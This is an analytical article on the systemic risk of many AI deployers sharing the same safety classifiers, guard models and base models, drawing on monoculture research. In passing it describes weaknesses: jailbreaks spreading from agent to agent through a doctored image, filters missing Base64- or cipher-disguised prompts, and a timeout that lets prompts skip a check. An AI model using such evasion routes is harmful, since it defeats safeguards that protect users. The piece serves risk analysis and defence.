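# Systemic risk when many deployers share the same safety classifiers and base models

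## How many products come to rely on the same models and filters

A company that offers an AI chatbot, search assistant or writing tool seldom trains the model inside it. It usually uses a base model, a large model that another organisation has trained on broad data. It then screens inputs and outputs with a safety classifier, a model that labels text or images as allowed or harmful so that the product can block or review them. An organisation that puts a model into a product or service is called a deployer, whether or not it trained the model. Base models are expensive to train and classifiers need large labelled datasets, so many deployers use the same few. Their products could then fail together, because one harmful message could get past every filter or one trick could work on every chatbot. This danger is called systemic risk, a term from finance for the risk that many institutions fail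 at once.

### The path of one request

In a bank's support chatbot, for example, an input filter checks each customer's question before it reaches the base model. If the question passes, the model writes an answer and an output filter checks that too. A person reviews suspicious exchanges and confirms or overturns the filter's label. Several safeguards around one model make up a safeguard stack, and harmful content has to get through all of them to reach anyone.

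The bank may run none of these layers itself. If it uses OpenAI's models through the Azure cloud, Microsoft by default filters prompts and answers with a group of classification models, for every model except the Whisper speech models. The default filters set a threshold of "medium" severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They check for jailbreaks (inputs written to get around a model's safeguards) only in the prompt. Microsoft also applies default safety settings to all models except audio models in Foundry, its catalogue of models from several makers, so a bank that changes its base model there may well keep the same filter.

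Customers can adjust the filters' settings but not what the classifiers learned. Microsoft trained and tested the text filters for those four harms on eight languages, and it warns that quality may vary in others. A bank with Polish-speaking customers therefore has the same gap as every other Azure customer that serves Polish speakers. Customers can also share human reviewers, because authorised Microsoft employees may assess material that Azure's systems flag and confirm or correct the label.

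Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, sells a filter called Firewall for AI. *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* describes how it sends prompts to Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, before they reach the customer's model. That model may come from OpenAI, Google or the customer's own staff. Llama Guard 3's training data ends at a fixed date, so it may lack the recent facts needed to judge prompts in categories such as elections and defamation, and this limit is the same for every customer. Cloudflare also allows each analysis two seconds, after which the system proceeds with whatever checks have finished. A slowdown in the Llama Guard service could therefore let prompts reach many customers' models at the same time without that check. At launch, the firewall screened only prompts. *Keep AI interactions secure and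 risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes a second Cloudflare product that also inspects the answers.

### What the products have in common

Azure's and Cloudflare's filters are hosted services, which means the supplier runs them and deployers send requests. Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, is an older example. When the supplier repairs or breaks a hosted filter, the change affects every deployer. With open weights, the supplier publishes the model's parameters and deployers run their own copies. No outsider can switch off or repair those copies, so a flaw stays in each one until its deployer replaces it.

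Most open-weight models are hosted on the website Hugging Face, where uploaders can record which model theirs was built from. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and traced which models were derived from which. The resulting network held 685,139 models, of which 61,386 were base models. Nearly all the rest were fine-tuned versions (trained further on new data), adapters (small trainable additions to a frozen model) or compressed copies. A small minority of models had a disproportionate share of the descendants, and 43.7% of the models in the network were linked in a single group.

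That last figure overstates how much the models share. Any chain of links makes a model part of the family, including merges of several parents, and the family contains BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5, which Google, OpenAI and Alibaba trained separately. Two members may have no parameters in common. The figure also counts uploads, many of which may have no users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) weights models by downloads instead. Fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16% and compressed models for 4%. Models at least two derivations away from an original account for 7%.

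Filters are also built from language models. To make a guard model, developers train an existing language model further until it returns a safety label instead of a conversation. Meta built Llama Guard this way from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), and Google built ShieldGemma from Gemma 2 (ShieldGemma Team, 2024). A bank that runs Llama 3.1 with Llama Guard 3 in front of it therefore has a filter and a base model with a common origin. If both picked up the same blind spot from the same early training, the filter will be weakest on the inputs that the base model also handles badly, which are the ones the bank most needs it to catch.

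Guard models from different companies can share the same origin. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), for example, is a Meta model with further training. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, lists the ancestry of 18: eight come from Alibaba's Qwen models, six from Llama, two from Gemma, and one each from Mistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Researchers picked those 18, and several are different sizes of one product, so the counts do not show how many deployers use each family. Ancestry does seem to affect quality. In the *TRACE* tests, guard models from Qwen generally detected unsafe content better than guards of similar size from other families. This comparison does not show whether guards from one family also miss the same items.

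Guard models built on different base models may still share training data. Inan and colleagues took prompts from a dataset Anthropic had released, used a Llama model to write responses, and had Meta's in-house testers label the resulting 13,997 items. Google's team added 14,000 examples from Anthropic to 120,000 synthetic ones, for which Gemini was the default generator, and selected 10,500 for training. Both filters therefore drew on Anthropic's data, though it made up only about a tenth of Google's starting pool.

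*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports that PolyGuard, a multilingual filter descended from Qwen2.5, was trained partly on machine translations of WildGuardMix, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. The guard model in *UniGuard* (2026) was built from another guard model, Qwen3Guard, and trained on cases from WildGuard and three other public collections.

This kind of pooling can carry one labelling mistake into several products. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral's classifier on about 54.1 million samples, 45.2 million of them from open-source text datasets. They report that many publicly available safety datasets contain wrong labels, and they discarded samples whose labels didn't match those given by an open-source language model. This filtering removes many wrong labels, but it misses those where the model makes the same mistake as the dataset.

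The hardest link to see is a shared teacher, a model whose outputs developers use to train other models in a process called distillation. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 as the teacher for classifiers small enough to run without a graphics processor, and reuses WildGuardMix as training data. The developers of GuardReasoner, a guard model based on Llama, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the reasoning for their training examples, about 460,000 steps, according to *GSPR* (2025). A deployer who checked only GuardReasoner's base model would find the link to Meta but miss the one to OpenAI.

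### Who supplies the shared filters

When Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard, the available moderation tools were hosted services with fixed policies. Newer open filters let each deployer write its own rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such models, fine-tuned from its open gpt-oss models and free to use and modify. The deployer supplies a written policy and the content, and the model reasons about them before giving a verdict. Because this takes time and computing power, for some domains OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to its internal equivalent. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models.

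In August 2026, the French AI company Mistral introduced Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier for text and images. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that it answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence, with a score from a single pass. It runs on one 16-gigabyte graphics processor. Deployers must host it themselves because Mistral offers no hosted version, according to the company's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*. Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* reports that Mistral built it to screen the data on which it fine-tunes its models and to moderate the inputs and outputs of the models in its product Vibe. A kind of harm that Shieldstral misses could therefore enter a model's training data and later pass the filter on its answers.

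Both filters reach deployers partly through ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that started in February 2025 with $28 million in funding. *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) reports that ROOST also distributes Osprey, an investigation tool donated by the chat platform Discord, and Coop, a console for human reviewers. Shieldstral's scores can feed Coop's review queues, and its yes-or-no decisions can trigger automatic enforcement in Osprey, so a small platform can get most of its safeguard stack from one source. ROOST intends its tools to be used this way. François expects common building blocks to reduce duplicated work and strengthen collective defences, and ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* refers to making open tools "the default foundation" of online safety.

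Deployers who run identical weights can still block different things if they write their own policies. It is unclear how much their decisions will differ, because Ponak calls it an open question how faithfully such models follow the written policy rather than the judgements they learned in training. ROOST's community also shares "policy packs", well-written example policies that may make deployers' own policies more similar.

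Public figures on adoption are thin:

| Tool | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 5,595 (August 2026) | Hugging Face downloads in the last month |
| Shieldstral | 166 (August 2026, one day after release) | Hugging Face downloads in the last month |
| ShieldGemma | 352,300 (May 2026) | Downloads from Ollama, a tool for running models locally |
| Osprey | More than 50 million a day (2026) | Events processed at organisations such as Bluesky |

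The figures come from ROOST and from the model pages of OpenAI, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* and Ollama. None of them is a count of deployers. One company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of people, while another's automated tests may download the same file every night. Neither Microsoft's documentation nor Cloudflare's announcements give the number of customers using their hosted filters, so nobody outside those companies can work out what share of products depends on either.

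### Systemic risk in numbers

Sharing need not make the average product any worse. Suppose each of 100 deployers has a 2% chance that its safeguards fail this year. The expected number of failures is two, whether or not the deployers share a model. Sharing changes the spread around that average. If n deployers each fail with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two of them, then for the number of failures

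variance = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r]

The part before the bracket is the variance in the number of failures if deployers fail independently. The bracket accounts for each deployer's tendency to fail along with the other n − 1. At r = 0, the variance is 1.96, and the chance of ten or more failures is about 3 in 100,000. At r = 1, where a single shared cause determines whether deployers fail, the variance is 196, and all 100 fail in 2% of years while none fail in the rest.

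Even small correlations between deployers' failures matter, because 100 deployers form 4,950 pairs. A correlation of 0.01 almost doubles the variance of the number that fail, to 3.9, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 21.4. However many deployers there are, the variance of the share that fails never drops below r p (1 − p), where r is the correlation and p is each deployer's probability of failure.

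Two patterns of failure can have the same average and variance but very different worst years. With r = 0.1, the 100 deployers might all fail together about once in 500 years, on top of ordinary independent failures, or a fault might hit about a dozen of them one year in six. The difference would matter a great deal to a regulator.

Similar arithmetic applies inside one product. A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. For two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂,

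P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two filters each miss 10%, together they miss 1% when the correlation between their misses (r) is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1. At r = 0.5, the second filter lets through 55% of what the first missed, and at r = 1 it adds nothing. When the miss rates differ, a moderate correlation can make the weaker filter completely redundant. With miss rates of 5% and 20%, r cannot rise above about 0.46, and at that value the weaker filter catches nothing that the stronger one lets through.

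A positive r means that the systems fail together more often than independent ones would (correlated failure), but it does not show why. Some inputs are hard for models in general, which is called item difficulty, and two filters with no common part will both tend to miss them. In the *TRACE* tests, all 18 guard models, across all five families, had trouble with harmful prompts disguised with Base64 encoding or a simple cipher. Such prompts may be hard to read, or the guards' training data may all have lacked examples of them.

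## The case that sharing turns one fault into many

Concern about shared software predates chatbots. In September 2003, seven computer security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on Microsoft Windows, which had 94% of US sales of consumer client software the year before. The report argued that this dominance left most of the world's computers open to the same viruses at the same time. It drew a comparison with farming, where growing several crops keeps one blight from destroying everything. The trade association that published the report had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, but it said the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

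### One exploit for every machine

The report is mainly about cascade failure, in which an attack spreads uncontrollably from one machine to the next. The worms Nimda and Slammer, programs that copy themselves across a network, spread this way. According to Geer and colleagues, they succeeded because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Spare machines are the usual protection against breakdowns. They help with random faults such as a broken disk, but not with a worm if they run the same software, so the report recommended using more than one kind of system. Similarly, a copy of a safety classifier on a second server protects a deployer from an outage, but it misses every message that the first copy misses.

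Uniformity also makes attacks more profitable. An exploit, which is a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw, costs about as much to develop for ten victims as for ten million. Suppose one costs $100,000 and earns the attacker $500 from each deployer it works on. If 1,000 deployers use the same filter, it earns $500,000. If they use ten different filters, with 100 deployers each, an exploit that works on only one filter earns $50,000 and isn't worth developing. But one that works on three of the ten earns $150,000, which is still profitable. Having many filters therefore deters this attacker only if most exploits work on just one or two of them.

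Patches were slow to reach vulnerable machines. The Slammer worm struck six months after the release of a patch that would have stopped it. Many home users didn't understand patches, and operators of critical systems were afraid to install them casually because a patch could break something else. When the developer of an open-weight filter publishes a better version, deployers who run their own copies face a similar choice between keeping the old version and risking that the new one breaks something.

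Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. Even under that limit, a single exploit could have reached half of the computers. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after their report came out, and three years later he insisted that the risks were unchanged, eWeek (2006) reported.

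The report describes the damage worms did to a mostly uniform network, but it had no diverse network for comparison. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) made that comparison in simulations and found that adding variety did not always make a network safer, because much depended on how secure the added software was. The simulations also showed that people who assume different programs have unrelated flaws will overestimate how much diversity hinders attackers.

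The argument from worms applies to AI products only by analogy. Identical copies of Windows have identical flaws, and a worm spreads between them without human help. But two chatbots on the same base model may have different instructions and filters, so a jailbreak can work on one and fail on the other, and a person usually has to copy it from one to the other. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against using "a quick analogy with agriculture" to condemn shared algorithms.

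### Two firms and one ranking

Sharing can do harm even when nobody attacks and nothing breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators make their mistakes independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but firms that use it get the same ranking, with the same mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its own ranking.

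Suppose there are three candidates. A is worth 1 to either firm, while B and C are worth 0. The true order is A, B, C (the order of B and C is arbitrary). Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard way to describe noisy rankings. Each swap of two neighbours that separates a ranking from the true order multiplies its weight by a number q, so a smaller q means greater accuracy. Dividing each weight by the total of all six gives the probabilities, rounded here:

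| Ranking | Swaps | Weight | Human, q = 0.5 | Algorithm, q = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 0 | 1 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
| A C B | 1 | q | 0.190 | 0.188 |
| B A C | 1 | q | 0.190 | 0.188 |
| B C A | 2 | q² | 0.095 | 0.085 |
| C A B | 2 | q² | 0.095 | 0.085 |
| C B A | 3 | q³ | 0.048 | 0.038 |

A human evaluator ranks A first with probability 0.571. The algorithm ranks A first with probability 0.605, second with probability 0.272, and last with probability 0.123.

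If both firms use the algorithm, they miss A only when the algorithm puts A last. When A is second, the first firm makes a mistake and the second firm benefits from it. The chance that one of them hires A is therefore

0.605 + 0.272 = 0.877

If both use humans, the first firm hires A with probability 0.571. With probability 0.286 it takes B, and the second firm's evaluator then prefers A to C with probability 0.762 (the total for the three rankings that put A above C). With probability 0.143 the first firm takes C, and the second evaluator prefers A to B with probability 0.667. The chance that one of them hires A is

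0.571 + (0.286 × 0.762) + (0.143 × 0.667) = 0.884

So the two firms do better with human evaluators, even though the algorithm is more accurate. On the first choice, the algorithm misses A 39.5% of the time and a human misses A 42.9% of the time. But after the first firm has missed A, a second firm using the same algorithmic ranking finds A 69.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% for a second firm using a fresh human evaluator.

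Each firm still has good reason to choose the algorithm. A firm is equally likely to hire first or second. In each sum below, the first number is the firm's chance of getting A when it hires first, and the second is its chance when it hires second.

| This firm uses | Its rival uses | This firm's chance of hiring A |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Algorithm | (0.605 + 0.272) / 2 = 0.439 |
| Human | Algorithm | (0.571 + 0.289) / 2 = 0.430 |
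| Algorithm | Human | (0.605 + 0.325) / 2 = 0.465 |
| Human | Human | (0.571 + 0.313) / 2 = 0.442 |

The two new numbers come from the same method as before. When a human evaluator chooses after the algorithm, the human picks A with probability (0.272 × 0.762) + (0.123 × 0.667) = 0.289. The algorithm prefers A to C with probability 0.793 and A to B with probability 0.690, so it picks A with probability 0.325 when it chooses after a human.

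Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 0.439 each, less than the 0.442 each would get if both used humans. The pair does best when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a human, which raises the chance that somebody hires A to 0.895. But neither firm wants to be the one with the human, because that firm would get only 0.430. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

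### How general the result is

In this example, with humans at q = 0.5, the trap exists only if the algorithm's q falls in a narrow range, between about 0.433 and 0.469. If the algorithm's accuracy is below that range, a firm whose rival uses it does better with a human. If its accuracy is above the range, two firms that share it do better than two firms with humans.

The general proof starts at the edge of that range, where a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or a human. A firm that uses a human does better if its rival uses one too, because a less accurate rival is less likely to take the best candidate first. Both firms therefore do better at this point if they use humans than if they share the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but together they are still worse off than if both used humans.

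Kleinberg and Raghavan proved for two firms that, under the Mallows model, such an algorithm exists for every level of human accuracy and any set of candidate values. They also computed one case with three firms and four candidates, in which each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm but would get 0.552 with humans.

Whether sharing does harm depends on the pattern of mistakes, which someone has to measure for any real system. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking one place at a time and favours better candidates at each step, sharing makes no difference, so firms should use the most accurate ranking. With fifteen candidates and a certain kind of random noise in their scores, a firm can even do better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

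The losses in these examples are small: under 1% in the worked case and about 4% in another that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated. They also constructed cases in which some candidates have negative value and sharing turns a total gain into a total loss. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that if no candidate has negative value, firms acting in their own interest get at least half of the best possible total, for any number of firms and rankings. This guarantee requires every ranking to be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If rankings can favour the worse candidate up to twice as often as the better one, the guarantee falls to a fifth. With no limit on the bias, the best possible total can exceed the actual one by a factor that grows with the number of firms.

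None of this proves that shared safety filters are harmful. In the hiring model, the second firm is worse off because its rival has already hired someone. Filters don't compete like this, since a message that one deployer blocks can still reach another. The model's point about second opinions does carry over to safeguard stacks, where a second filter checks what the first has let through. An independent second filter can catch more than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes as the first.

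### Costs that fall on others

Economists call a cost that one party's choice imposes on others an externality, and the hiring example contains one. When the first firm switches from a human to the algorithm, its chance of hiring A rises by 0.023 and its rival's falls by 0.012, so the pair gains. When the second firm switches too, its chance rises by 0.008 and its rival's falls by 0.026. The second firm still switches because its rival bears the loss.

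Deployers could be in the same position. Suppose the most popular filter has a 2% chance of failing in any year, an independent alternative has a 2.2% chance, and a failure costs a deployer $1 million. The popular filter saves each deployer an expected $2,000 a year, or $200,000 across 100 deployers. But if it fails, it fails for all 100 at once, which would almost never happen with independent filters. Customers would then have no working service to switch to, and investigators would have more cases than they could handle. If this extra damage to other people exceeds $10 million, the 2% chance of it outweighs the $200,000 saved. No single deployer has a reason to prevent this, because switching would raise its own expected losses by $2,000 a year and only reduce the number of deployers affected from 100 to 99 in a year when the popular filter fails.

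The argument depends on failures doing more harm when they happen together. If 100 failures in one week do no more harm than 100 spread over fifty years, deployers are right to use the more reliable filter, and sharing it does no harm. Geer and colleagues cite an estimate of nearly $30 billion in damage from a single worm, SoBig. That is a total, so it doesn't show how much less the same infections would have cost if they had come one at a time. Applying the argument to safety filters requires data on what happens to users, victims and investigators when many products fail together.

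Deployers also have some reasons of their own to be different. A filter that few others use is a less profitable target for attackers, so a deployer that adds variety gets part of the benefit. Competition can also favour variety among AI models, as Raghavan (2024) showed with a mathematical model in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*. Raghavan tested this with language models playing Scattergories, a word game that rewards correct answers nobody else has given. This pressure is probably weaker for safety filters, because a bank wins few customers by having a filter that catches different threats than other banks' filters do.

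### From one algorithm to shared base models

The firms in the hiring model share a whole algorithm, but most AI products share only parts, such as a base model or some training data. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compares a base model (which it calls a "foundation model") to a part used in many cars or aeroplanes. A bias or failure in the model could spread to everything built on it, much as a manufacturing fault in the part would. Like the hiring model, this is an analogy, and it is imperfect because a car maker fits the part as it comes, while a deployer can train a base model further and may remove the fault. The paper says such uniformity "is not inevitable" and calls for research on how much of it survives this adaptation.

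In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) made this worry testable. Kleinberg and Raghavan had used the term monoculture for decision-makers with the same algorithm, and Bommasani and colleagues widened it to cover systems that were only built in similar ways. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that if decision-makers share components such as training data or models, "they will tend to systematically fail the same individuals or groups". Their conference abstract adds that the more systems are built on the same data or models, the more alike their outcomes will be. This remains a hypothesis, and their own tests gave mixed results for shared models.

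If models built from the same base share its faults, two guard models built from Llama should miss more of the same harmful messages than one built from Llama and one built from Qwen. A fair test has to separate this effect from the overlap that occurs because some messages are hard for any filter to catch.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) extends the concern to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves and may interact with one another. Agents that share a base model may fail together, but their similarity could also make it easier for them to cooperate. As evidence of the danger, the review cites studies in which the same jailbreak worked on different language models. That evidence is ambiguous, because if a jailbreak works on models that share no parts, sharing can't be the whole cause, and a deployer that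 changes its base model may still be vulnerable. The review leaves the remedy open. Giving each agent a different personality in its instructions might be enough, for example, or developers might have to train the agents differently.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that, if current trends continue, many agents will run on a few similar base models and so share security flaws and biases. Overlapping training data and distillation could make these shared flaws and biases worse. An agent that works as intended when tested alone can still contribute to harm across a network, so a developer that tests one agent at a time could miss the problem.

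Agents also make the comparison with worms more realistic, because they pass messages to each other without a person in between. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2024) in which one doctored image spread a jailbreak through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, for instance, the jailbreak reaches a million agents in about twenty steps. Other researchers have shown that text-only jailbreaks can also copy themselves from agent to agent.

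Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly language models behave when they trade in a simulated market. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining behaviour was correlated across models, so the variance of its average could not fall below 0.010 however many models were added. That is about half the variance of a single model, 0.021. Correlation puts the same kind of floor under the variance of the share of deployers that fail in a year.

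The similarity helped when the models had good information. Prices followed true value more closely when more of the simulated traders were language models. Ross and colleagues then gave every trader the same commentary, which falsely described the displayed value as 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Each simulated market used a single model, sometimes mixed with traders who bought and sold at random, so the experiment can't show whether a mix of different models would have resisted the false commentary better.

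In the comparison of seven models, pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, but pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than pairs from different companies. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, too few to rule out an effect of the company. Ross and colleagues also leave open whether the pattern holds outside financial markets. If it holds for safety classifiers, a deployer that buys its second filter from a different company will get less protection than the component-sharing hypothesis suggests.

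## The case that sharing is harmless or makes products safer

If models from different companies already fail alike, deployers lose little by sharing one. Hedden and Raghavan go further and argue that sharing often does no extra harm even compared with using fully independent systems. Their main example in defence of monoculture is hiring, also the subject of the 2021 model with which Raghavan helped to start the debate. They find the most common objection unconvincing and think the others count against only some forms of monoculture.

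### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a candidate turned down by one firm won't necessarily be turned down by every firm that shares its hiring algorithm, as critics usually fear, because the firms aren't choosing from the same pool. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the list for the next firm. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, had already made this point with a model of a large job market.

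In a simple example, two firms in turn each hire one of three candidates (A, B and C), and every ranking of the candidates is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C comes last in two of them, so C is jobless a third of the time. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C misses out in six pairs where the first firm hires A and the second prefers B to C, and in six more where the first firm hires B and the second prefers A to C. That makes 12 pairs out of 36, so C is again jobless a third of the time.

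If each firm instead hired everyone who scored above a fixed mark, separate algorithms would give a candidate several chances to pass, and fewer people would be jobless. Hedden and Raghavan set this case aside because it assumes there are more jobs under polyculture.

Even if the number of jobless people stays the same, monoculture might shut out a whole social group. It seems that one biased algorithm would be enough to do this under monoculture, while under polyculture all 90 would have to share the bias. But a candidate can end up jobless without coming last in anyone's ranking. Someone whom all 90 firms rank second gets nothing if each firm has a different favourite. Which system is riskier depends on what one assumes about the algorithms, as in this example with ten groups of ten candidates:

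| Assumption | One shared algorithm | Separate algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Every ranking is equally likely | Same risk for each group | Same risk for each group |
| Every algorithm puts some whole group at the bottom | Certain to shut out a group | May leave every group with a job |
| No algorithm puts a whole group at the bottom | Cannot shut out a group | Could still shut out a group |

Hedden and Raghavan don't think any of these assumptions is obviously more realistic than the others. Their argument therefore shows only that theory alone can't settle whether a shared algorithm is safe for minorities, and that data on real algorithms is needed. Peng and Garg say their results don't address the worry that monoculture could spread racial or economic bias.

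Hedden and Raghavan show that polyculture, like monoculture, can leave the same people jobless year after year. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire A and C again, and B is still jobless. Under monoculture, the firms share one ranking, so a change in who is ranked last always changes who is jobless.

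Monoculture may also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because an auditor can trace every outcome to one ranking, whereas under polyculture outcomes depend on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire. Similarly, a tester who finds that a hosted filter misses threats in Polish has found the gap for every customer with the same settings.

### Many algorithms in one

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that independent algorithms together contain more information than one. In Peng and Garg's model, each firm's score for a candidate contains a random error. Under polyculture, a candidate gets a job if any firm scores them above a common cutoff. As the number of firms grows, candidates' highest scores separate the strong from the weak almost perfectly, provided that very large errors are rare enough. Under monoculture, a single error can determine whether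 a candidate gets any job. Monoculture does give successful applicants their first choice, because an offer from one firm means an offer from all.

Hedden and Raghavan answer that real algorithms don't make independent errors, because they learn from overlapping data and assess the same CVs. They also point out that a supplier could combine many algorithms into one ensemble and give it to every firm. They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, where the typical error in a firm's score was half as large as the typical difference between a candidate's ability and the average. The ensemble, which averaged all the firms' scores, chose slightly better candidates than polyculture did, and a single ordinary algorithm was further behind. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out, so with 25 firms the typical error falls to a fifth of its original size.

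Some think the most compelling objection to a shared system may be that it can stop learning. If a good job candidate does badly at first, the system may never recommend that person again and so never discover its mistake. Separate systems are less likely to all overlook the same person. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate systems did better than an ordinary shared system, but an ensemble had smaller losses than either.

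Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are practical for hiring, because someone would have to repeat every firm's data collection or ask every hiring manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Safety filters are easier to combine because they already exist as software, and a supplier could run several open ones on each message. Each filter would add computing cost and perhaps delay, which matters to a service like Cloudflare's, which allows two seconds for the whole analysis. The ensemble would catch more only if its members missed different things, and every deployer using it would still miss whatever it missed.

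### A limit on the loss from selfish choices

The guarantee that selfish firms get at least half of the best possible total also supports the defence of monoculture. To prove it, Kleinberg and colleagues compared the best arrangement with an equilibrium, in which no firm would gain by being the only one to change its ranking. When a firm's turn comes in the equilibrium, the candidate it hires in the best arrangement is either still free or already hired by a firm with an earlier turn.

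If the people already hired account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is at least half as large because it includes their value. Otherwise, the people still free account for more than half. Each firm could switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement and expect to do at least as well as hiring its free candidate. At equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so together the firms must already be getting more than half of the best total.

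Kleinberg and colleagues also constructed a case that comes close to the limit. In a version with ten firms, one of 1,024 candidates is worth 1, another is worth 0.8 and the rest are worth nothing. Each firm can use either of two shared rankings. The first puts the best candidate at the top and everyone else in random order. The second puts both valuable candidates somewhere in the top ten. The firms get a total of 1.8 if they all use the second ranking, because they hire both valuable candidates, but barely more than 1 if they all use the first, because nine of them are choosing at random. Yet when all ten use the first ranking, no firm wants to switch alone, since its expected gain would fall from about 0.101 to 0.098.

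The firms share a ranking in both the good and the bad outcome, so the loss in this example comes from their choice of ranking, not from sharing as such. The proof assumes that each candidate is worth the same to every firm, in addition to its conditions on negative values and biased rankings. It also covers only the firms' gains, not harm to anyone else.

### Standard computers for the US Air Force

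Security researchers had a similar argument about Windows. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called the view that identical software is exceptionally vulnerable an oversimplification. Their argument grew out of a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which was requiring new desktop computers to run almost exactly the same software. The workshop report, Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), distinguishes between three kinds of attack:

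| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of identical software |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a computer | Safer, because experts can design one secure setup |
| Technology | Errors in the software itself | More dangerous, because every computer has the same errors |
| Trust | Access that computers in a group give one another | Safer than a mixture, which gives the attacker more kinds of flaw to choose from |

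The report advised the Air Force to go ahead with identical computers and add "artificial diversity", which means automatically rearranging each copy of a program, for example by changing where it keeps things in memory. An exploit written for one copy will then usually crash another copy instead of taking it over. This advice depended on the belief that configuration mistakes were the most common weakness, but the workshop had no data on this.

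For AI products, this reasoning supports sharing settings more than sharing models. A small deployer may set a filter's threshold badly or leave a check off, and a supplier's defaults protect against such mistakes. A jailbreak that exploits something the classifier never learned is more like a technology attack, and sharing the classifier makes it worse. Rearranging the classifier in memory wouldn't help, because every copy would still produce the same outputs. The report describes a similar limit on artificial diversity, which doesn't stop attacks on a flawed standard that all the programs follow correctly.

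Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, later saw weaknesses in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he noted that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. He also thought the argument had understated the cost of diversity. A company that runs two operating systems needs expertise in both, and he considered one system secured by experts far safer than two run by less expert staff. Two systems also give little of the protection that a crop gets from hundreds of varieties. He still called monoculture dangerous, but thought it more important to invest in protecting the systems already in use.

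### One filter, many people looking for its flaws

Supporters of shared safety tools argue first that sharing lowers costs. Juliet Shen, head of product at ROOST, told Platformer that most of the safety engineers and product managers her team interviewed were frustrated at having to build the same crucial tools from scratch at every company (*An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs*, 2025). Surman and Bdeir argue in *Open source AI safety for everyone* that many start-ups, non-profits and governments lack even the basic safety tools that large technology companies have. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a report on a meeting of more than 45 specialists, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) found that duplicated tools, which often don't work together, raise costs, especially for developers who use open models, since most closed models already come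 with some filters.

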